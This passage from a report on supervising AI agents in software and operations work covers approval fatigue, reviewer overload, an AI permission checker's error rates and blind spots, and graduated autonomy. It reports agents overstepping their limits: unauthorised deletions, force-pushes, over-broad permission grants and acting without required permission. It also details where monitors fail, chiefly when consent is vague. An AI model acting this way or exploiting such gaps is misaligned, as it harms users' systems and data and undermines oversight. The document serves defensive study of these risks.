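One factor is how long the approver has been reviewing. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* summarises research by Mackworth and others showing that people get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, and that nobody can pay attention efficiently for hours.

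People are worse at catching problems when problems are rare. When untrained people search images for a target that appears in 10% of them or fewer, they can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Sometimes people get used to giving the common answer and give it too quickly, which could easily happen with an "approve" button. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts.

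People also become complacent about an automated system when they have other tasks to do at the same time, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. Developers who use agents are normally in this situation, because they delegate work in order to do something else.

Experience does little to prevent complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that it affects experts as well as novices, and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. So as agents improve, people may catch a smaller share of the agents' mistakes. Suppose an agent issues 10 dangerous commands in every 1,000 and its reviewer catches six, so four get through. A better agent issues two, and its more trusting reviewer catches 20% of them, so an average of 1.6 get through. The company is safer only because the agent improved. The reviewer now stops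 an average of 0.4 dangerous commands in every 1,000 instead of six, but still has to answer every prompt.

Attempts to fix the problem have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments that tested measures such as slowing people down and having two people search together. The only measure that improved detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, and it also increased false alarms. A company could try something similar by planting harmless test prompts among the real ones, but the evidence on planted targets is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* presents them as a remedy, whereas in breast screening they did no better than having two people examine each image.

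A baggage screener knows what a knife looks like, but an engineer may read a dangerous command attentively and still not understand it. The research therefore explains why testers got worse during a session better than it explains why they did badly from the start.

### More changes than reviewers can read

People also have too little attention for reviewing finished work. Most of the evidence concerns pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year.

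By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that human reviewers were not doing less work, since they commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before while the total tripled.

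Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after an AI-written change. The missing reviews may rarely have caught anything important, automated review may have made up for them, or the damage may not have appeared yet. He et al. warn that these measures miss outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its figures may not be typical.

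Other studies suggest, less clearly, that the problem is wider. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that AI code review removes the difficulty of keeping up. Its interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they are already falling behind.

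In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agents. Requiring a second engineer to approve changes to production, as Amazon did after its outage, relies on the same limited supply of reviewers.

### When approval works

Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The advice is reasonable if the review differs from the one its testers did, and the evidence suggests four conditions the review should meet.

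The reviewer should get few approval requests. An engineer who spends two minutes on each of 200 requests a day needs more than six and a half hours, so in practice she will spend only seconds on each. Five requests at ten minutes each take less than an hour. Limited credentials, sandboxes and automated checks can handle most of the rest. Filtering out harmless requests also makes dangerous ones less rare among those that remain, which should help the reviewer catch them.

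But showing people fewer prompts does not by itself help them catch more overreach. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model handled the harmless-looking actions and sent participants only 10 of the 18, including all seven cases of overreach. They still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than participants who reviewed all 18 actions.

An approval request should show the effect of the action. "Delete table sessions_old?" gives the engineer little to judge. Adding "the mobile app last wrote to this table four seconds ago" would probably stop her from approving it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a system that produces such information automatically. It runs each command in a copy of the environment, gives the approver a short report of the files and network connections the command touched, and rolls the command back if the approver refuses. The approver in that design is another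 model, but the same report could go to a person.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production without scrutiny. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that a concrete preview gives people something to check. Like any dry run, a preview would also miss the retailer's warehouse scanners.

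The reviewer therefore has to know the system. At the retailer, the right person is the engineer who has restarted the login service before. Whoever is free may be no better able to judge the request than Anthropic's testers. Companies do not always send requests to the right people or check most carefully where people know the least. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, changes made with AI by people who did not own the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those by core members.

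The approver also needs enough time to investigate and the freedom to refuse, and she has the least of both during an outage. If she spends ten minutes finding out what still uses "sessions_old", customers cannot log in for another ten minutes. If the request arrives at three in the morning, the agent has to wait until she wakes up and opens her laptop.

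## Can another AI model check the agent's actions?

A second model can review an agent's actions at any hour, usually within seconds. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example, because Anthropic has published error rates for it and outside researchers have tested it. It stopped most dangerous actions in some tests but fewer than one in five in another.

### How auto mode decides

Fixed rules first allow actions that can usually do little harm, such as searching files or editing the project's own code, which version control can restore. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to a language model that acts as a fast filter. It answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the material again, reasoning step by step, and decides whether the user authorised the action. Most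 actions never reach this slower step, which keeps the cost down.

The checker has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletion, switching off logging, or changing jobs that the agent didn't create. Most of these rules don't apply if the user specifically asked for the action. According to Anthropic's documentation, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code project, but "force-push this branch" does. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised. Nobody had asked the agent at PocketOS to delete anything, so a checker like this would have had good reason to stop the deletion, though nobody has tested it on that case.

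The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action, or the results of the agent's commands, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tested other combinations on its collection of overeager actions, adding the explanations and results made the checker less accurate, possibly because a longer record is harder to read. With only the actions to go on, the checker missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

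Hiding the results also keeps useful facts from the checker. If an engineer writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the checker can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. At the retailer with the failing login service, the checker would see "Customers cannot log in, please fix it" and a command to delete the table "sessions_old". It would not see a log entry showing that the mobile app had just written to that table, even if the agent had opened the log a minute earlier.

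A company can fill some of these gaps in advance. The checker reads the project's instruction file, so a line such as "never restart the login service on a Friday" would reach it as well as the agent. By default, the checker treats any system with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive, but administrators can list the actual production systems instead.

The checker also reviews the handover when an agent delegates part of its task to another agent. The second agent receives the first one's instructions as if they came from the user, so any unauthorised step the first agent added would look authorised from then on.

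After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If a script started the agent and there is nobody to ask, the run ends. Scheduled runs in Anthropic's cloud instead wait until somebody opens the session and answers, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

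### The first error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported results for an AI checker on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and 52 real overeager actions. The checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and let through 17% of the overeager ones, or about nine of the 52.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter and decide what the checker should see, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) also criticizes such vendor tests for covering one agent on a closed set of cases.

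In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but treated vague consent as permission. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to force-push, or treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

This weakness matters a lot for operations work, where requests are often vague. "Please fix it" could seem to permit almost anything that gets customers logged in again. Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the checker might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when the model knew too little about the environment. It still recommended running agents in isolated environments.

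### Why most blocks can be wrong

If dangerous actions are rare, most blocks will be false alarms even when the false-block rate is low. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the March error rates, the checker blocks about 8 of the 10 and misses 2. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. About 8 of the 48 blocks are therefore correct, or one in six.

The share of correct blocks depends heavily on the assumed rate:

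| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The same arithmetic shows why auto mode needs the slower step. On its own, the fast filter missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. With 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, it would catch about 9 and block roughly 850 harmless ones. Adding the slower step lets about one more dangerous action through but removes about 800 false alarms.

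Blocking a safe action by mistake usually does little harm, because the agent is told the reason and tries another way. But an engineer who reviews the blocked actions will mostly find false alarms, and may loosen the rules as a result.

The number of blocks is also weak evidence of how much harm the checker prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and presents this as evidence that the checker is useful. But if a typical session contained 26 actions and the false-block rate were 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if no agent did anything dangerous.

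Anthropic's examples of individual blocked actions are better evidence. In one, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. In another, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs. In both cases the action didn't fit the request or was far too broad, and the checker could detect this from the command.

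### The independent stress test

The checker did much worse in a test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of operations work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. One request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", on a system where other jobs had very similar names. A fixed policy determined which targets each request authorised.

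The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of which affected something the user had not authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81.0% (margin of error 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes, or 19.8%. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

The 81% and 17% figures come from different sets of actions. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work and had seemed wrong to someone, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Telling these targets apart often requires knowing who owns a job or which service is unhealthy, but this checker doesn't receive the command results that contain those facts.

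The stress test also counted every unauthorised change, including any among the 93 changes that the fixed rules had let through without review. This explains only a small part of the gap, because the checker still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised changes among the 160 it did review. It also blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Half the requests concerned low-impact systems, such as a development queue, where a missed unauthorised change would have done little damage. On the high-impact half, the checker missed 74.7% of the unauthorised changes and blocked 34.8% of the authorised ones. It was useful for service restarts, where the share of tasks completed safely rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

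The checker missed 94.4% of unauthorised changes when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, though differences between the tasks explain part of the gap. Ji and colleagues suspect the checker reacts to how sweeping a command looks rather than whether the user authorised that particular target. If so, it would be bad at catching mistakes like deleting "sessions_old", a single table with a harmless name.

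The test covered auto mode as of April 2026, using one model, simulated tools and a single attempt at each request. A Claude model judged whether each action was safe, and a human who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. The researchers warn against applying their rate to ordinary use. But the retailer's vague requests are closer to the stress test than ordinary coding is. If the agent's dangerous actions were as hard to recognise as those in the test, about 8 out of 10 would get through instead of 2.

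### Later results from Anthropic

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert malicious actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the checker, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved code runs, the checker is now shown which changes could be lost.

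Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the actions the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use. Malicious actions also differ from typical overeager ones, where the difficulty is judging whether vague consent covers the action. The announcement gives no new figure for real overeager actions, so it's unclear whether the 17% has improved.

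In the flagged sessions compared in the same announcement, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model rated the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and auto mode had a lower rate of unrequested harm at every level of severity.

The comparison could still be misleading, because both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and 63 of them contain serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. The safety systems might flag more auto mode sessions because users give auto mode longer tasks. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction and understate the benefit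 of auto mode.

Another problem is that the grader is a model, which may accept vague consent as readily as the checker does. It would then record some of the checker's misses as actions the user requested, making auto mode look safer than it is. To settle the question, Anthropic could randomly assign users to the two modes and have people grade a sample of all their sessions.

### When the agent and the checker make the same mistake

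In March, auto mode's checker and the agent in the stress test both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If an agent proposes deleting a table called "sessions_old" because it assumes the table is abandoned, a checker running on the same model may well make the same assumption.

Such shared blind spots make a second checker less useful. Suppose a company uses two checkers that each miss 17% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same action only 2.9% of the time (0.17 × 0.17), so about 3 of every 100 dangerous actions get through. If they always miss the same actions, 17 get through, the same as with one checker. Real pairs presumably fall in between, but none of these studies measured where.

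A checker can catch some of an agent's mistakes even when both run on the same model. In the stress test, where they did, the checker blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised changes it reviewed. The checker has different instructions and no task to finish, which may help. *DelegationBench* (2026) compares models' judgments about when an agent needs permission with their behaviour in the same scenarios, and reports that the two differ. A model may therefore act without permission when it would have said, if asked, that permission was necessary.

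Even a different kind of checker, such as a person, can make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, the human testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. So the commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise.

*Shall We Approve?* suggests that missing information can matter more than which company made the model. It tested an agent and a checker from different companies on 102 tasks. In each, a user asked the agent to run a tool that did its job but also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no checker and 62.7% with Anthropic's auto mode as the checker. The researchers ran auto mode's check on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's own version may perform differently.

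Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, so a checker that read only these could not tell the two apart. When the researchers also gave their own checker the whole conversation, it reduced harm to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it also received a report of what the command had done in a disposable copy of the project, harm fell to 7.8% and it blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

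In one of these tasks, the user asked for a database migration, and the migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but the other checker blocked it after seeing in the report that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

A company would therefore probably gain more from giving its checker better information than from buying a second model. But the checker still has to interpret that information well. With a weaker model, the report reduced wrong blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm occurred in a third of the tasks. The method also can't rehearse a request that takes effect on somebody else's servers, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's volume. The rehearsal has to block such a request or simulate a response, so it shows where the request was going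 but not what it would have done.

Leaving the agent to check its own work was less effective. One system in the study showed the agent what each command had changed and let it undo the changes. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm.

### What fixed rules do better

No model interprets a fixed rule, so the rule can't share a model's blind spot, and a request like "please fix it" can't be misread as permission. In Claude Code, a company can set deny rules, which block an action before the checker considers it, and ask rules, which always send the action to a person. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* notes that deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that lets nearly everything else run without asking. Fixed rules produce the same result every time, so an engineer can test them in advance.

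Companies can also write rules for the checker in ordinary language, but these are less dependable because a model has to interpret them. Some rules block an action whatever the user wants, while others allow it if the user specifically requests it or an exception applies. Developers can override the second kind by adding their own exceptions, so Anthropic recommends deny rules for actions that must never happen.

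Fixed rules work best for actions that are almost never right, such as deleting a production database, and work badly when the right decision depends on circumstances. A rule against deleting any table would protect "sessions_old", but it would also stop the agent from removing a temporary table it had created. Fixed rules also cover only the cases that someone thought of in advance.

In a broader set of 682 tasks, *Shall We Approve?* found little difference between auto mode and a checker that used fixed rules and consulted a model only when the rules were inconclusive. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, 15.0% with the rule-based checker and 19.7% with no checker. The retailer could also combine rules with a model by forbidding the deletion of production tables, requiring an engineer's approval for every restart of the login service, and having the model check all other commands.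 The engineer would then get a request before any Friday restart, even if nobody had told the checker about the warehouse scanners.

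## When should an agent be given more autonomy?

An engineer who has approved the same harmless restart a hundred times will want the agent to stop asking. The company's decision should depend on how well those restarts predict the next one. An autonomy level is a step on a scale of how much an agent may do without human approval. Google starts agents at a level where people approve their actions and raises the level as evidence accumulates, a policy it calls progressive authorisation.

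### One incident at five levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues define Google's five levels by who does each part of the work:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the fix | Carries it out | Handles complex incidents from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | System | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | System | Person | System | Person |
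| L3, high autonomy | System | System | System | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | System | System | System | System |

@IT's *猶予は5分 Googleは生成AIで障害対応をどう効率化しているか* (2026) describes a simulated incident, published by Google, that helps show the differences. An alert fires, a restart fails to fix the problem, and the cause turns out to be a logic error in a recent configuration change.

At L0, an engineer does everything after the alert, which Google expects her to acknowledge within five minutes. She opens the dashboards, decides on a restart and types the command. When the restart fails, she searches the logs by hand until she finds the faulty change. At L1, the agent gathers the logs and measurements and suggests the restart, but she still decides whether to do it and runs the command herself.

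At L2, the agent prepares the restart, she approves the plan, and the agent carries it out. When the restart fails, the agent keeps investigating. It finds that other services in the same group of servers are healthy, which suggests the problem is in this service's own software or settings. It traces the failure to the configuration change within two minutes, then writes a patch for her to review. The simulation ran roughly this way, with the agent in the role Carlesso calls a copilot.

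At L3, the agent would restart the tasks without asking and tell the engineer afterwards. Google limits L3 to well-defined scenarios, so she would probably take over once the restart had failed. At L4, the agent would continue alone by undoing the configuration change, checking whether the errors stopped, and trying something else if they didn't. It would close the incident only when the service was stable.

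Each higher level of autonomy has stricter requirements. L1 mostly requires tools that can collect and analyse the data. L2 requires an agent that reliably proposes correct actions, and the company needs a safe way to carry them out. L3 requires high precision, strong safety controls and engineers who trust both. L4 requires an agent that can resolve incidents no simple playbook covers.

Google regards the step from L2 to L3 as critical because at L3 nobody sees an action before the agent takes it. At L2, an engineer who notices a bad proposal loses a minute, whereas at L3 the agent makes the change to the live system. Waiting for her answer at L2 also slows the agent down, which limits how often it can repeat a mistake before anybody notices.

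How much protection a company loses by moving to L3 depends on how reliably its engineers refused dangerous commands at L2. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. If a company's own engineers did no better, moving to L3 would reduce safety only slightly, but L2 would have been less safe than the company believed.

At L3, software has to do the approver's job. Google gives much of that job to Actus, its control service for production changes, which can downgrade an L3 request to L2 if the risk looks high. Engineers can also withdraw every agent's L3 permissions at once. Google's incident-handling agent, AI Operator, currently works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

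### How Google tests an agent before promotion

A coding agent can practise in a sandbox, where a failed attempt does no harm. But in Google's podcast, Haria doubts that anybody would let a "rookie agent" drain a group of production servers to test its diagnosis. Google therefore compares the agent's answers with records of how people handled real incidents.

The evidence is scattered across chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. A program called IRM-Analyzer assembles these into a timeline of what the engineers suspected, checked and did. Postmortems, the written reviews that follow large incidents, are another good source. Medrano Llamas explains in the podcast that the timelines in postmortems often record the steps that led to the fix as well as the fix, so Google can check whether an agent took sensible steps or just guessed correctly.

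Each incident also needs a label stating the correct fix. Google uses three grades:

- **Bronze:** a program assigns the label using rules of thumb.
- **Silver:** a program assigns the label, and Google calibrates its confidence against labels that experts have checked.
- **Gold:** a human expert has verified the label.

Wrong labels can raise or lower an agent's score. Suppose an agent matches 90 of 100 Bronze labels, and experts then find that 8 of the labels are wrong. The agent's true score could be as low as 82%, if it made the same 8 mistakes, or as high as 98%, if it was right in all 8 cases. Google has experts review a varied sample of incidents to measure how far off the score is.

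Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, including the agent's reasoning and choice of tools. Ordinary code then scores the proposed fix, which counts as correct only if every detail matches the Gold label. For example, "Roll back the release" fails because it doesn't name the program and the version. This strictness makes sense for L3, where no engineer will fill in the missing details. It probably marks some good alternative fixes as wrong, but that error only delays giving an agent more autonomy.

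The labels may be less reliable than the scoring. When an engineer reports that she has contained an incident, the system generates a description of what she did, and she accepts, corrects or rejects it. This produces Gold labels with little effort, but a tired engineer may accept a plausible description just as she might approve a plausible command. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often that happens. They write that agents advance only after sustained, statistically significant success against Gold data, but don't publish the success rate or number of incidents that Google requires.

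### What memory and runbooks can supply

A new engineer at the retailer with the failing login service would learn about the warehouse scanners on the job. An agent has to learn such things from written records, which some companies now create for this purpose.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's system for testing and releasing code breaks. Before each investigation, the agent reads a log of the causes, fixes and pitfalls of past incidents, and it adds an entry after each new incident. When a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the agent's permanent instructions. One 617-line set of instructions covers every step that an engineer, Sachin Malhotra, takes when investigating one kind of bug.

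The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Its fixes are mostly code changes that an engineer reviews before release. Anthropic, which sells the product, doesn't compare the agent's performance with and without its log, so it's unclear how much the memory contributes.

Google does something similar on a larger scale. According to Malesevic and Heiser, its AI Insights system extracts lessons from known incidents and gives them to agents during new ones. Other agents write runbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for handling a known problem, and revise them based on how well they worked.

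Written notes work well when the agent lacks a fact. Haria recalls that some of Google's tools gave times in UTC and others in Mountain time. Engineers knew this from experience, but the agent didn't. The team fixed this by making every tool report the time at Google's headquarters and noting the change in the agent's instructions.

Notes seem to help less when the agent lacks judgment. In his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes servers that lose their saved calculations and have to repeat the work. The graph then shows requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude kept concluding that demand had risen and that the company needed more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He says that a note in its instruction file fixes that one case, but Claude still confuses correlation with causation in the other 99.

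The records can also be wrong. Palcuie finds that Claude writes readable postmortems but settles too quickly on a single cause and lacks context, such as why a team never tested its backup database. If nobody corrects the draft, later agents will rely on the mistaken account. His team tells the model to mark any uncertain passage, and people must resolve every mark before a postmortem becomes official.

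Even accurate incident records leave out the accidents that people prevented. Nobody at the retailer restarts the login service on a Friday, so no recent incident record shows what would go wrong. An agent could read every postmortem the company has and still not know about the scanners. So an agent's memory of past incidents is a good reason to trust it more with problems that resemble old ones, but a much weaker reason with unfamiliar ones.

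### What a clean record proves

Suppose the retailer's agent has made *n* changes without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the changes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, it is approximately 3/*n*. The table assumes that the agent makes 200 changes a day:

| Changes without a failure | Time needed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible at that rate |
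|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.5 days | 1% | Two a day |
| 3,000 | 15 days | 0.1% | One every five days |
| 30,000 | 150 days | 0.01% | One every 50 days |
| 219,000 | 3 years | 0.0014% | One a year |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, but the record alone can't show that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the agent would need roughly 470 changes to bring it down to 1%, compared with 300 if none had failed.

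This method is too slow to rule out rare disasters. Showing that failures happen less than once a year takes three years without a failure, and showing that they happen less than once a decade takes thirty. A smaller company has even less evidence, because at ten changes a week it needs almost six years to make 3,000 changes.

The bound also fails if the changes are not independent or if future work differs from past work. If fifty servers have the same fault and the agent restarts all of them, that should count as closer to one success than to fifty. If the agent has restarted the login service only between Monday and Thursday, even 300 restarts don't show that it would be safe to do so on a Friday. For actions that could destroy the company's data, tighter permissions and a tested backup protect better than a long record.

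The company should also count every proposal the agent makes, including those an engineer refuses. At L2, an engineer may have refused the agent's worst proposals, so a record of only completed changes makes the agent look safer than it would be alone. The company should later check a sample of the approved proposals too, since some mistakes get approved and take weeks to surface.

An agent's track record becomes weaker evidence for giving it more autonomy when its model, tools or tasks change. A new model behaves differently from the one that produced the record, even if the vendor describes it as an improvement. A new tool gives the same model new ways to fail, and a new task may depend on local facts that never mattered before. The record still has some value after such a change, because the permissions, rate limits and backups that contained earlier mistakes still work.

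Companies can rebuild some of the evidence quickly by running the new model on stored incidents. Google does this with nightly tests that an agent has to pass before each release. But logs and dashboards expire, so a company can't fully replay old incidents unless it saved that data. It could also let the new model propose fixes to live incidents for a few weeks while the old arrangement still handles them.

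### Promoting a class of action

An agent's track record covers only the kind of work it has done, so a company can extend its autonomy one class of action at a time. A hundred successful restarts are some evidence that the next restart will go well, but almost no evidence that the agent can safely delete a database table. Google, for example, lets AI Operator act alone on minor incidents but not on critical operations. By contrast, a developer who turns on full automatic approval, as experienced Claude Code users increasingly do, extends the agent's autonomy to every class of action at once.

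Teams usually start by giving agents autonomy over routine work. In *Agents in Action*, a conference talk about Google, Peetz and Medrano Llamas give the examples of capacity alerts, stuck rollouts and noisy low-impact tickets. They also mention that the right repair steps can be a matter of opinion, which suggests that an agent could apply a fix that one engineer prefers and another would reject.

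TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* describes rollbacks, restarts and capacity changes as suitable for agents because they follow recognisable patterns. It quotes a co-founder of Komodor, which sells such an agent, as estimating that the agent resolves about 30% of cases alone and only informs a person.

Classes of action have to be fairly narrow. "Restarting a service" is too broad because it covers both a web server with nine identical neighbours, where a mistake does little harm, and the login service that the warehouse scanners depend on. A useful class might be "restart one web server while at least eight others are healthy", because the same things can go wrong each time.

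The disadvantage of narrow classes is that each one has less evidence behind it. If all 3,000 clean changes belong to one class, they bound its failure rate at 0.1%. If they are spread evenly over thirty classes, each class has only 100 changes and a bound of 3%. The retailer could reasonably accept 3% for web servers, where recovery takes a minute. Deleting customer records could stay at L2 indefinitely, since no achievable record would justify L3 and an engineer would see only a few such requests a month.

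### The case for moving faster

Every minute of delay harms customers. Medrano Llamas points out in the podcast that what matters is how long users are affected, and that an agent can find a way to stop the damage before anybody knows the cause. Haria estimates that an engineer takes three or four minutes just to reach her desk.

Google reports that, in controlled comparisons, suggesting a probable cause to engineers cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%. Dashboards built automatically for each incident cut it by about 44% for the incidents they supported. Both results are for L1, where people still make every decision. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figure for the additional time L3 saves.

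A company can estimate whether the time saved is worth the risk. Suppose waiting for an engineer's approval adds ten minutes to each of 100 routine outages, or about 17 hours in total, and the engineer would have caught one bad action. Letting the agent act alone then reduces total downtime unless that action causes more than about 17 hours of it, which a bad restart rarely would. The calculation doesn't work for deletions, because downtime doesn't measure lost data.

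Agents may be able to handle more autonomy than people give them, which Anthropic called a "deployment overhang" in a February 2026 study. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could already have worked for longer. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

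Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks that take a person almost five hours, but cautions that METR's tests have no real-world consequences. The estimate is based on a 50% success rate, which would be a very poor standard for unsupervised changes to a production database. The argument that agents can handle more autonomy than they are given is more convincing for coding, the source of most of this evidence, than for operations.

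The same study used a model to classify agents' actions through Anthropic's programming interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that share applied to the retailer's 200 changes a day, about 198 could go ahead because they could be undone, and one or two would need an engineer. The retailer's share might be higher, because the study's sample covers every kind of tool use, including actions that change nothing.

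### Who takes over when the agent fails

Apart from the agent's own mistakes, the main argument for caution is that the people who have to step in may lack the experience to do so. Palcuie argues that senior engineers are good at handling incidents because they have been through many and have watched others work. If an agent finds the fault and suggests the right rollback, the engineer who approves it may learn nothing. Junior engineers lose the easy incidents they would have practised on, and may face a major one without ever having typed a rollback command under pressure. He also worries that engineers who no longer get woken at night will have less reason to fix the underlying faults.

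With more autonomy, agents would take over the routine incidents that prepare engineers for the hardest ones, which engineers would still have to handle. AI Operator calls a person when it can't find the cause or when an incident falls outside its limits, and Actus asks for approval when production is behaving strangely. The host of Google's podcast raises the same problem, citing a well-known paper, *The Ironies of Automation*. Haria says he would not want agents to shield engineers from outages so completely that they never hear about them, because engineers learn to design better systems from outages.

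Papapanagiotou and colleagues reply that preserving manual skills artificially is counterproductive, because manual work cannot keep up with the volume of changes that AI produces. They think engineers should move from responding to incidents to designing safeguards, curating Gold data and governing what agents may do. The argument about volume is strong, because if agents quadruple the number of changes, as Google expects, a company can't quadruple its on-call staff to match.

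But the new job still requires skills that today's experts learned by handling incidents. An expert has to recognise the right fix to verify a Gold label, and has to know what a restart does to the warehouse to write a rule against Friday restarts. Google's reply doesn't explain where the next generation will learn these skills, and neither side offers measurements of how quickly the skills fade.

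Google's own design principles also allow for the possibility that people may have to take over, since they require a manual or automated backup for every agent and a continuity plan for AI failures. An agent can fail at the same time as the systems it looks after. Palcuie's job includes repairing Claude during outages, when he can't use Claude to help, and any company that relies on a Claude-based agent to respond first to incidents would lose that agent in the same outage.

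The retailer could keep its engineers in practice by having them handle some routine incidents, perhaps one in ten, even after the agent has earned L3 for that type of incident. Those incidents would last a little longer. The retailer could also have new engineers work through the stored incidents it uses to test its agents. This wouldn't delay any customer's login, and it would show whether the engineers could still manage without the agent.

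## What arrangements have organisations adopted?

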